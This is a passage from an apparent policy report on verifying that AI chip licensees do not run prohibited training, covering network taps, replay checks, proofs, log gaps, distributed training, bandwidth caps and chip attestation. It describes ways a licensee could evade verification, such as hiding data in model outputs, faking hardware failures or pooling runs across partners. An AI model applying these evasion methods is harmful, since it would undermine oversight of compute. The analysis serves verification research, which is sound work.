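If the gateway works, the licensee can't send out the results of undeclared work without leaving hashes that it may later have to explain. It could still leak data by faking hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 600 bits a day from the example fleet. It could hide much more in the answers themselves. The facility has to tolerate small differences when it re-runs them, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information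 per word-piece, or 20 million bits a second for 100,000 chips generating answers at full speed. At that rate, the licensee could send out a model with 405 billion weights, which takes up about 810 gigabytes, in under four days. This is a worst case, in which the licensee controls every answer, and closing the channel depends on re-running the work more exactly.

The gateway does more to limit the harm from a prohibited run than to prove that there wasn't one. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out hidden work inside, and they leave it to other methods to find covert computing. A licensee could train a prohibited model and keep the weights on its own drives. The run would break the licence as soon as it passed 10^26 FLOP, even if the weights never left. The design also assumes that guards or sensors prevent anyone from carrying a drive out or using a hidden radio link.

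Taps inside the data centre would test the licensee's claim more directly, because chips that train together have to exchange data. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya notes that operators can add taps to existing data centres at different levels of the network. But Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a link between these chips would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to log random samples or process the data immediately. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines taps with wiping the machines' memory and accounting for their capacity.

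### Prototypes of network taps

Nobody has yet built the Oxford gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, since commercial hardware exists for the individual parts.

The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design tested one of those parts in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A server with a 32-core processor received artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit-per-second link and hashed every packet as it arrived. Small packets are harder to hash at that speed because more of them arrive, up to 595 million a second.

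| Packet size | Could the server hash all the traffic it received? |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes (the minimum) | No, even though the test equipment couldn't fill the link |
| 512 bytes | No |
| 1,500 bytes | Yes, with every method except BLAKE3 |
| 4,096 bytes | Yes, with every method except BLAKE3 |
| 9,000 bytes | Yes, with every method |

This result is encouraging because data centres often use large packets for AI work. But the licensee controls the size of its packets, and could send enough small ones to make the tap drop some, leaving gaps in the record. A verifier would therefore have to limit the number of small packets or use faster hardware. The test also used a whole server for a single link, and some links in AI data centres are already two to four times as fast as the one tested. A specialised network card, which would take up less room, handled only 162 billion bits a second.

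The fast methods, AES-GMAC and SipHash, are designed for use with a secret key. If only the verifier has the key, the licensee can't forge a hash, but it also can't check that the device sends out only genuine hashes. The Oxford design depends on that check, so it may not reach the same speeds unless the verifier reveals each key later.

Tests of complete systems have begun. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures.

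### Re-running part of the declared work

Captured traffic is useful only if the verifier can find out what produced it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter can't confirm that declared work ran. In *replay*, the verifier reruns a random sample of the declared work on a trusted cluster. If the licensee declared that a certain model gave a certain answer to a prompt, the trusted cluster should produce the same answer.

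In practice the answers often differ slightly. Chips round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. That order depends on the chip model, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can make the model choose another word, which then changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely word every time.

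Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far an answer deviates from what the verifier expects. Language models normally pick words partly at random, so the licensee and the verifier use the same starting value for the random numbers. More than 98% of the word-pieces then match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. The verifier scores each deviation and averages the scores over many word-pieces. With 300 word-pieces, the verifier could distinguish almost perfectly between the declared model and a version with its weights compressed to four bits. Checking an answer is also often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the verifier can feed in the whole answer at once.

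The method was less sensitive when the verifier had to accept answers from different chip models. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, differences between A100 and H200 chips made it hard to detect a slight change in how randomly the model picked its words. Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the verifier may not have to tolerate any differences. Standard inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among the chips stayed the same. The only exceptions were some models with compressed weights, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program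 that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chip models on an ordinary processor. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

Exact replay can provide a clue that work is missing from the record. If the licensee adds undeclared requests to a batch, the rounding of the declared requests usually changes, and replaying them at the declared batch size no longer reproduces the recorded results. However, batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 word-pieces, and some newer software, including DeepSeek's, deliberately makes results independent of batch size. Cankaya suggests that the rules could require software whose results depend on batch size. That still wouldn't expose undeclared work run in separate batches.

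The number of checks is manageable. Replaying 3,200 randomly chosen answers gives a 96% chance of catching a licensee that misreports one answer in a thousand. Cankaya estimates that around 30 server processors could do this every day for a large inference service. If the licensee had invented records to cover a run of 10^26 FLOP, the 56 random checks calculated earlier would again give a 99% chance of detection, provided the invented records failed the replay.

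Invented records might still pass a replay check, because replay shows that an input and an output belong together, but not which chip did the work or when. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in methods that check only a fingerprint of the model's internal values. An operator could write any text, run the model over it to obtain the fingerprint, and pass. Shared random numbers prevent this for inference, and hashes that the verifier received at the time prevent the licensee from inventing the record later.

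### What became of proof-of-learning

The idea of replaying training goes back to *proof-of-learning*, a method from 2021. Shavit adapted it for his transcript checks after other researchers had fooled the original version. The verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the updates and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

Proof-of-learning has since led to several lines of research, but not to an accepted standard:

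- *OVIG* objects that many replay checks reduce a stretch of training to the distance between its end points. It compares the gradients instead, which are the corrections that the chips calculate for the weights, and allows for as much variation as honest runs on different hardware show.
- *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records of the model's errors and the size of its updates to decide which stretches to repeat. It assumes that the auditor may see the training data and weights, which a licensee with trade secrets would want to avoid.
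- *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims for a record that a verifier can check with substantially less work than repeating the run. The work still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Much of this research is meant for customers who pay another company to train a model and worry that it did less work than it charged for. The verifier of an export licence worries instead that the licensee did more training than it declared. A method that reliably exposes skipped training steps doesn't necessarily help to find an undeclared run.

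### The cost of exact replay

Critics doubt that a large company could make all its work exactly repeatable. The mathematical software, the communication between chips, the custom code and the supply of training data would all have to behave identically every time. A single exception would prevent a match, and every software update could introduce one. The requirement would also burden permitted work, which would give companies a reason to move their most important projects to unmonitored chips. *OVIG* also describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems that developers have optimised for speed.

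For inference, the objection looks fairly weak. Cankaya got exact results from unmodified software without slowing it down. Making results independent of batch size reduced speed by about 20% in earlier work, but DeepSeek reports a minimal loss. A licensee that records its batch sizes doesn't need this feature.

Training is harder to repeat exactly because some of its standard routines add numbers in an unpredictable order, although Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer repeatable alternatives because they make training more stable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. But developers often have to split each layer of a larger model among several chips, and the repeatable settings available for this reduce communication speed between the chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre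 and colleagues' total estimate of 2–10% for a run costing $100 million doesn't include this loss. They propose custom software to avoid it, but that software hasn't been written yet.

Sampling keeps the computing needed for replay small, but the licensee has to make all its work repeatable because it doesn't know which parts the verifier will choose. If that slowed the example fleet by 5%, the licensee would lose as much computing as 5,000 chips provide. It may accept that loss as a condition of buying the chips. As a compromise, the verifier could require exact replay for inference, which makes up most of a commercial fleet's work, and accept approximate checks for declared training runs.

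### Why proving one run doesn't exclude another

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the licensee prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights, so the verifier wouldn't need a trusted cluster. But these proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about half an hour to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose lighter methods because they consider full proofs too computationally demanding to be practical.

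Sampling also shortens this work, since 56 randomly chosen proofs at half an hour each would take about 28 hours. But leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and training is harder to prove than inference. An existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove one small update to a 13-billion-weight model when training changes only a few added weights. A training run contains many thousands of updates, most of them far larger.

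Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking parts of a training run instead of proving all of it. The developer would commit in advance to the data, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. If the auditor challenged a step, the developer would repeat it and prove that a random selection of the calculations matched the hashes. The researchers expect a working demonstration in about three years and list 13 open problems. Their method doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models fall into at least one of these categories.

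Even with a perfect system of this kind, as with genuine training transcripts, the licensee could prove everything about one run and leave another unrecorded. A rule built into the proof system, such as a limit on total FLOP, wouldn't catch the second run, because the licensee would never enter it into the system.

Proofs can help rule out a second run only if they are part of compute accounting and cover nearly all of the fleet's time. Each proof would have to be tied to particular chips and hours. Otherwise, the licensee could do the declared work on hidden chips and free up the listed ones for other work.

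*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead proposes proving something about all the work in a data centre. It relies on the idea that inference naturally divides into separate pieces, while a frontier training run can't be divided that way. An answer depends on a fixed model and a prompt that may take up a few kilobytes, whereas each training step depends on all the steps before it, through weights that can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The paper argues that a data centre can't pass its tests while training a frontier model, even with algorithms designed to pass them, and that the operator wouldn't have to reveal confidential information. If this is right, the method would suit the licensee's claim much better than proofs of individual runs. A fleet that also does permitted training would still need another method to cover that training.

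### Idle chips

An idle chip leaves no record of work, and neither does a chip whose records the licensee has suppressed. The verifier therefore needs positive evidence that a chip was idle. Idle time can be substantial because commercial fleets keep spare capacity for busy hours. If the example fleet is idle 5% of the time, that is 1.8 million chip-days, or more than 60% of what a prohibited run would need.

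The sealed meters used in compute accounting can show which servers had no power. For chips that have to stay ready, the firmware could sign an entry every hour even if nothing happened, so that a missing entry would be noticeable. The verifier could also use the memory test described earlier, which fills a chip with random data. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps with a channel for uploading data could run this kind of check on most of a cluster's memory. The check could also confirm that the memory holds the weights of a permitted model waiting for requests. Using random data would leave the licensee somewhat less ready to serve customers, because a chip filled with it can't answer requests until it has reloaded the model.

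### Crashes, repairs and lost logs

An honest operator's records would have gaps too, because hardware fails. The example fleet would have about 17,500 failures a year at the rate mentioned earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which was one every 30 minutes. If each failure took one chip out of service for a day, the gaps would add up to less than 1% of the chip time needed for a prohibited run.

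But a failure can stop a whole training job. If each of the 17,500 failures stopped 10,000 chips for ten minutes, the fleet would lose 1.2 million chip-days a year, more than 40% of a prohibited run. So the number of failures isn't enough to show whether the total lost time is suspicious. The verifier has to compare each gap with other evidence. After a real crash, the power draw should fall, and the job should resume from its last saved weights. The verifier can check that it did resume from those weights by replaying the steps on either side of the gap.

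The pattern of the gaps also matters, because most hardware failures should be scattered across the fleet. If the same 8,000 chips keep losing their logs, or if a group of chips with fast links to each other stops logging with no record of a crashed job, the verifier has a good reason to inspect them. Cankaya and colleagues likewise suggest looking for suspicious failure rates in the recorded traffic.

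A gap in the records doesn't prove cheating, but the verifier can't treat it as harmless, because a licensee with something to hide would then discard the relevant logs. A reasonable rule is to count every unexplained chip-day as one that could have gone to a prohibited run, and to agree in advance on how many to allow. For the example fleet, an allowance of 1% of the year's total would be 365,000 chip-days, about an eighth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP would need. Exceeding the allowance would lead to inspections rather than an accusation.

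If a disk failure destroys a month of logs for one of the fleet's thirty halls, 100,000 chip-days are left unexplained, which is within the allowance. If it destroys the hall's logs for the whole year, the gap is 1.2 million chip-days. Even if the verifier is convinced that the failure was an accident, it has no evidence of what those chips did.

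## Experiments on training spread across sites and owners

An unexplained 1% of the example fleet's year is far too little for a licensee to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP alone, but it may be enough with partners. If ten licensees with 100,000 chips each share such a run equally, each supplies 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 790 chips for a year, or 0.8% of its fleet's time. All ten would have broken their licences, but each fleet's accounts could look as good as an honest company's.

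### Why checking each fleet separately isn't enough

A verifier that oversees all ten licensees can treat them as one large fleet. This works well for random inspections but less well for compute accounting, because innocent gaps in the ten fleets' records add up along with any that hide prohibited training. In the table, each licensee has 100,000 chips running at 40% utilisation, and the verifier lets each leave 1% of its chip-days unexplained.

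| Licensees sharing the run | Share of each fleet's year | Chips per fleet if the run lasts a year | Runs of 10^26 FLOP that fit into the combined gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7,900 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2,600 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 790 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.26% | 260 | 3.8 |

With eight or more licensees, the tolerated gaps in compute accounting add up to enough compute for a whole training run. To prevent this with thirty licensees, the verifier would have to cut the tolerated gap to about 0.26%, which is smaller than several ordinary accounting errors.

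An unmonitored partner is a bigger problem, because the verifier has no account of its computing. If the partner supplies most of the computing for a prohibited run, the licensee can take part in the run and still truthfully account for more than 99% of its own fleet's time.

However, chips that train one model together have to exchange data, which fleets serving unrelated customers don't need to do. Whether a verifier can rule out pooling therefore depends mostly on how much data has to move between the groups of chips and whether the verifier can see or block it.

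### How distant chips train one model

In an ordinary large training run, many copies of the model work on different pieces of text. After every step, the copies exchange and average the corrections they have calculated, so that they stay identical. Each message is about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, one exchange would take about eight days, and the about 235,000 exchanges needed for the full training would take 5,000 years.

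Distance is a much smaller obstacle when sites are linked by dedicated optical fibre. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 model, with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips in one data centre, then again with the chips divided between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The divided set-up reached over 96% of the original speed. Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, according to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company links two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of fibre and sells them as one cluster.

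Companies spread training across sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes the largest clusters as outgrowing single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt cluster spread over several sites, which could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. A verifier therefore can't treat heavy traffic between a licensee's sites as suspicious in itself. But someone has to lease or lay the fibre, and the verifier can ask where each strand ends.

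*Low-communication training* makes do with much slower connections. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. In general terms, it works like this:

1. Each group of chips receives a copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps.
2. The groups then exchange the total change in their weights since the last exchange, average it, and continue from the common result.
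3. To shorten the messages, they can round the numbers or send only some of the changes.
4. In later versions, the chips keep computing while the data are on their way.

Douillard and colleagues let the groups train alone for up to 500 steps at a time, which cut the traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is about as bad as losing a third of the training compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster. If ten groups lose about as much as eight, the ten licensees would need 1.2% of each fleet's annual computing capacity, instead of 0.8%, to match the quality of a central run of 10^26 FLOP, which would make the verifier's job only slightly easier.

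Google DeepMind (2026) has since developed a version called Decoupled DiLoCo for data centres around the world. It divides a training run into separate "islands" of chips so that a hardware failure on one island leaves the others largely undisturbed. A verifier that shuts down one site may therefore fail to stop the run.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because the chips that generate answers can use weights that are a few steps old. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised run of this kind at the end of 2025, more than 800 machines helped train a model with 32 billion weights. The chips that generated answers did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights.

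### How large these runs have become

The companies that publish low-communication runs mostly want to pool spare chips over the internet. In May 2026, the largest such run Rahman knew of was Covenant-72B (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Two months later, *Agora* (2026) presented Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards that joined and left throughout the run. Each contributor held only part of the model, and nobody ever had all the weights. For each unit of computing, the network processed 63% as much text as a central cluster of H100s would have.

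| Run | Weights | Size in FLOP | How many times smaller than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | about 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |

The figure for Pluralis-8B follows from its 500 billion word-pieces of training text and the usual six operations per weight.

Covenant-72B was about 1,000 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and about 2,000 times smaller than the reported size of GPT-6 Astra. Decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held.

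A limit written into a licence stays fixed, however, and twentyfold annual growth from Covenant-72B would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two years. That growth is doubtful because volunteers would first have to find the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could complete about 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI considers the shortage of chips a more serious obstacle than slow connections, and thinks that a combination of existing techniques could probably support training over the internet at frontier scale.

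The 200-fold gap is only mildly reassuring about the licensee's claim, because it largely reflects how many chips volunteers have gathered. Ten licensees with a million data-centre chips between them would have no such shortage, and they might also have much faster connections than a volunteer at home. Still, nobody has publicly tested these methods anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, so the loss of quality at that size is uncertain.

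### Slow links between small groups

If the verifier can't count on distance to prevent pooling, it could deliberately make the connections too slow. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces this idea to the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, a small set of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to network with other chips. Scher and Thiergart later explained in more detail why limiting the links between such sets could block training but allow inference, and suggested tentative values for the limit.

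Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, another model with 671 billion weights. Its corrections take up about 1.3 terabytes, and in ordinary training each copy of the model has to send and receive that much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 260 gigabytes a second. In inference, each copy can work alone, so a group of 72 chips, each generating 10,000 word-pieces a second, needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second to deliver its answers. They stress that these are rough estimates, but training needs on the order of 100,000 times as much communication, so even a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

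An interconnect limit doesn't prevent training inside a group, which is acceptable if the groups are small enough. At 40% utilisation and the chip speed assumed for the example fleet, a group of 128 chips performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 62 such groups working together for a year. Passing the model from one group to the next would be no faster than using a single group, since only one would be working at any time.

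### The July 2026 test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested such a limit on two servers, each with two A100 chips, connected by a link that could carry 100 billion bits a second. A program on both servers recorded how much data passed between them. They trained Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and a smaller model that activates only some of its weights for each token. They also ran inference on models that produce text, images and short videos.

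| Work | Data exchanged between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text inference | about 10 kilobytes a second |
| Image generation | bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Video generation | less than image generation, with longer pauses |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | nothing for most of the time, then bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |

The proposed threshold for traffic between the servers is 1 megabyte a second. All the inference work stayed below it once the models had loaded, and ordinary training exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. A second rule raises an alarm if more than 2 gigabytes pass between the servers in an hour. Image generation could exceed that limit if it ran at its highest rate for the whole hour, so a company that produces many images might need a different one.

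In the low-communication run, the servers trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges. This reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of traffic at least 150 times the threshold.

The experiment tested an alarm, but the same threshold could also serve as a hard cap on the link's speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect such a cap to prevent training in a reasonable time. This looks right for ordinary training, since 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. But the low-communication run's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours, so for a model this small the cap would delay low-communication training without preventing it. The cap should work better against the runs that matter, because larger models need larger messages, about 50 times as large for a model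 with 405 billion weights. The hourly rule would still be useful, because a link running at the full capped speed would carry 3.6 gigabytes an hour and set off the alarm.

The limit of 1 megabyte a second is specific to this set-up. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving text at full speed needs 1.4 megabytes a second, so a real limit would have to be higher for larger groups. They chose their thresholds partly by looking at the graphs and recommend developing a proper method for setting them.

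### What the test leaves open

The monitor was ordinary software running on servers that the licensee would control in a real case. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and don't consider it fit for use. The monitor also covered only the main network connection and the links inside each server. A complete monitor would have to cover every network port, including the ports used to manage the machines. Readings were 15 seconds apart, so a short burst of traffic could fall between two of them, although it would still count towards the hourly total.

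The test also used only four older chips and small models, unlike a commercial fleet. Commercial inference clusters often divide one model among dozens of chips in several ways at once, and they use techniques that the test left out. The test did not include non-AI work or the short experiments that take up much of a developer's computing. Any of these might need more communication than the inference in the table.

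Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, which is probably the most important gap for current models. A capped group could generate answers for a training run elsewhere, since answers are small. It would occasionally have to receive new weights, which is a large transfer, but ordinary inference also starts with loading weights. Loading a model with 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes, would take more than nine days at 1 megabyte a second, so any usable limit needs an exception for loading models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either allowing rare bursts or passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts to check whether the model may enter. The server looks safer, because the verifier would notice if a group kept receiving slightly different versions of the same model.

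They also didn't test methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights, which need less communication too. How much this matters depends partly on whether the licence counts the original training when a licensee trains a downloaded model further.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses a *DPU*, a network card with its own processor, to limit the traffic of a single server tray, which holds a few chips. They consider the prototype a success. Such a card could enforce the limit separately from the server's main software, which addresses part of the spoofing problem. The card would still be in the licensee's building, so the verifier would need seals or inspections to make sure nobody had replaced it or run a cable around it.

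A limit of this kind would also keep chips out of large training runs that the licence allows, and the licensee couldn't easily move them to such runs when customer demand falls. It therefore suits chips used only for inference, with compute accounting covering the rest of the fleet.

### Why a cap around a whole site is weaker

Rahman is much less favourable about bandwidth caps, although he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Aaron Scher, who supervised the July experiment. The two studies cover different caps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would slow the links between small groups of chips to far below normal data-centre speeds. Rahman examines limits on a whole site's internet connection, and asks whether a regulator can ignore small clusters because they have only a limited internet connection.

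He doubts that capping connection speeds would work, for several reasons. A fast internet connection costs very little compared with the chips at a site. There are too many broadband customers to audit, and small sites could be scattered among homes. A cap low enough to hinder training would slow everyone's connection far below present speeds, which he considers politically unacceptable. Low-communication training can also adapt to slower connections. He considers monitoring traffic no more promising, because nearly all internet traffic is encrypted and the regulator could analyse only its volume and route.

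Most of these objections concern sites that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier does know about a licensee's declared data centres and could have access to their cables. But even there, a cap around the whole site has a weakness that a cap around each group doesn't have.

Suppose all 100,000 chips in the example fleet are at one site and each serves text at 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the site needs to send out about 2 gigabytes a second. If it trained a model with 405 billion weights with a partner elsewhere, its chips could first combine their weight updates over the fast internal links, so that only one 810-gigabyte set had to leave the site. Sending it at 2 gigabytes a second would take about seven minutes.

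If the verifier divides the same total among groups of 128 chips, each group can send about 2.6 megabytes a second, which is still enough for its customers. But each group that joins the run has to send the 810 gigabytes itself, which takes 3.7 days. INTELLECT-1, by comparison, alternated between 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of communication. Compression would shorten the transfer for both the groups and the site, so a limit needs a generous margin, but the groups would still be hundreds of times slower than the site.

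Rahman is therefore less critical of the fixed set, which he says would directly block the exchanges that DiLoCo relies on. He objects that current chips don't have the mechanism, and that nobody can add it to chips that lack suitable firmware. It would therefore miss many chips that companies already own. External network cards like Amodo Design's may get around this at declared sites. They can't restrict a partner's hidden chips, though they may stop the licensee's own chips from training with them.

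At sites where small groups are impractical, the verifier would have to rely on recording what crosses the boundary, as in the gateway design described earlier.

### Runs split among cloud providers

A customer can pool chips without the owners knowing by renting some from each of several cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid a reporting rule. The paper distinguishes between splitting a run into consecutive jobs, splitting it into simultaneous jobs, and disguising training as other work.

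Their proposed check has two stages. First, the cloud company compares each job with three thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only some counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24, because a customer might combine many small jobs.

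The second stage adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs:

- Consecutive jobs count together, because each could continue from the weights of the one before.
- Simultaneous jobs count together if they exchange more than a certain amount of data.
- The check then combines both kinds, in case the customer has split the run in both ways.

If the total exceeds the limit on operations or on speed, an inspector investigates further. Seferis and Fist include the speed limit because they aim to slow a prohibited run, not to make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, and consider the system effective if cheating would take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

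This would require cloud companies to share data that they mostly keep to themselves today. Each would have to verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to the other companies or a central body, including the hardware, duration, link speeds and amount of data going in and out. Seferis and Fist think this is practical because fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and they already collect most of the information. The companies could replace customers' names with code numbers. The hard part is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

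The argument is most convincing when a run is split into consecutive jobs, because neither splitting the run nor adding fake activity to disguise it reduces the number of operations. An honest cloud company that knows its customer only has to add up the operations across that customer's jobs.

Simultaneous jobs are harder because the result depends on the threshold for exchanged data. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the size of a frontier model multiplied by the number of updates. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights at two bytes each and 235,000 updates, that product is about 315,000 terabytes. A threshold 1,000 times lower, at 315 terabytes, would catch a run that exchanged data 500 times less often than usual, but would miss it if the messages were also eight times smaller. Catching that run would require a lower threshold, which might also catch customers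 who only copy large data sets from one provider to another.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if groups could train with almost no communication. They thought this unlikely to matter soon, partly because the experiments they knew of involved at most a billion weights and four servers. Low-communication training has since produced Covenant-72B, a model more than 70 times as large. They also suggest that any training job that exchanges data with the outside world is suspicious, but this is now weaker evidence because companies openly sell clusters that span two data centres. Their paper contains no experiments, so the method's rate of false alarms is unknown.

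The method also fits the licensee's claim poorly, because it assumes that cloud companies report honestly and that only their customers cheat. It would help an honest licensee discover that a customer was using its chips for a tenth of a prohibited run. But if the licensee is a partner in the run, the check depends on data that the licensee supplies, and an unmonitored partner supplies none. The method also adds up jobs under one customer's name, so several customers acting together could escape it unless someone noticed that their jobs were exchanging data.

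### Which countermeasures look strong

Rahman rates six measures against spread-out training, separately for companies acting alone and for states. He also rates the burden on everyone else and gives a recommendation for each measure.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
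| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. The second column applies to a licensee that cheats on its own, and the third to one that cheats with its government's help. No measure in the table rates higher than medium against a state.

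Training spread across sites is particularly vulnerable to whistleblowers because it needs staff at every site, and any of them could report it. For an export licence, whistleblowers may be more useful against a ring of ten companies than against one licensee with a single secretive partner. Evidence from inspecting one group of chips may also lead inspectors to the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing one of them.

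The memory limit corrects a flaw in a proposed international agreement. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the original draft required registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The new version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper gives a smaller cost increase of about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. By either estimate, the rule makes pooling more expensive and easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. A licence that exempted small clusters from monitoring would need the same correction.

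The chip registry is the only measure rated high against companies and at least medium against states. Spread-out training is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips and is harder to carry out if most chips are registered. But a run can mix different kinds of hardware, so a licensee could combine its registered chips with older ones that no registry covers.

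## What tracking real chips has shown

Chipmakers, governments and journalists have tried to find out where exported AI chips end up, but none has a complete answer. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that its tracking service covered over 100,000 chips, which would be about one in 200 of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. A verifier that has approved even a single licensee's purchases still needs a way to check that the chips are where the licensee says they are.

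### How a chip proves its identity

In *inventory attestation*, every chip on the list has to prove that it is still there. The check works like this:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a secret key in the chip. It keeps the matching public key with the chip's serial number. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can create one.
2. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
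3. The chip signs this number together with its identity and a hash of its firmware, and sends back the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the firmware hash with those of approved versions. Because the number was new, the licensee can't have replayed an old answer.
5. The verifier looks up the chip in the chipmaker's sales records. It also lists all the chips that the licensee bought but that haven't answered.

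Nvidia's tracking service already does much of this. Nvidia says that an agent, a small program on the customer's server, collects evidence from the chip and signs it with certificates stored on the device. A remote service then compares the evidence with reference values for the firmware.

The last step provides some evidence that the list is complete, because the chipmaker keeps the sales records, not the licensee. If the licensee bought 100,000 chips under its own name and declared 92,000, the other 8,000 would show up as missing. But if it bought the 8,000 through a reseller, the records would list them under another company's name. To find them, the verifier would also need responses from every other buyer's chips, so that it could identify the chips no buyer had accounted for.

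A signed answer is also reliable only if the key stays secret. If an engineer extracts the key from a chip, an ordinary computer can answer in its place while the chip is used somewhere else. The verifier would therefore still have to visit some of the chips, as in Shavit's design.

### How signal delay shows a location

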